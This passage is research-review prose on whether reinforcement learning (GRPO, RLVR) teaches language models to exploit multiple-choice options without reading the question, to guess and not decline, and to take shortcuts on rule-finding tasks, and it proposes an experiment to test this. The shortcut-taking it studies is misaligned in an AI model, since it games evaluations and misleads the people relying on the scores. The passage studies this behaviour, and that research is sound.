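Balepur and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and another to imitate the correct answers directly. Both versions beat chance when given the options without the question, and GRPO had no large advantage. So reinforcement learning didn't make this small model much better at using options than ordinary training did, but both kinds of training could have improved the skill. In *From Small to Large*, models trained on medical data depended more on the options than general models did, which hints that training might have this effect. Medical training often includes exam questions, but these models may differ from the general ones in other ways too.

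The before-and-after evidence is better for the claim that RLVR makes models more willing to guess. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals often fall sharply after such training and that models attempt far more factual questions. One would expect this when the reward counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but the finding concerns open-ended questions as much as closed ones. Helff and colleagues compared two OLMo models on rule-finding tasks and similarly found a few more shortcuts after more reinforcement learning.

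Liu and colleagues' experiment is still the closest to a direct test, but the wider gap they found after multiple-choice training could be largely due to the model having less practice in writing answers. Giving the same models the options without the questions would avoid this problem, because every model would only have to name a letter. If multiple-choice training teaches models to exploit the options, the model trained on the original questions should improve more on this test than the one trained on the rewritten questions.
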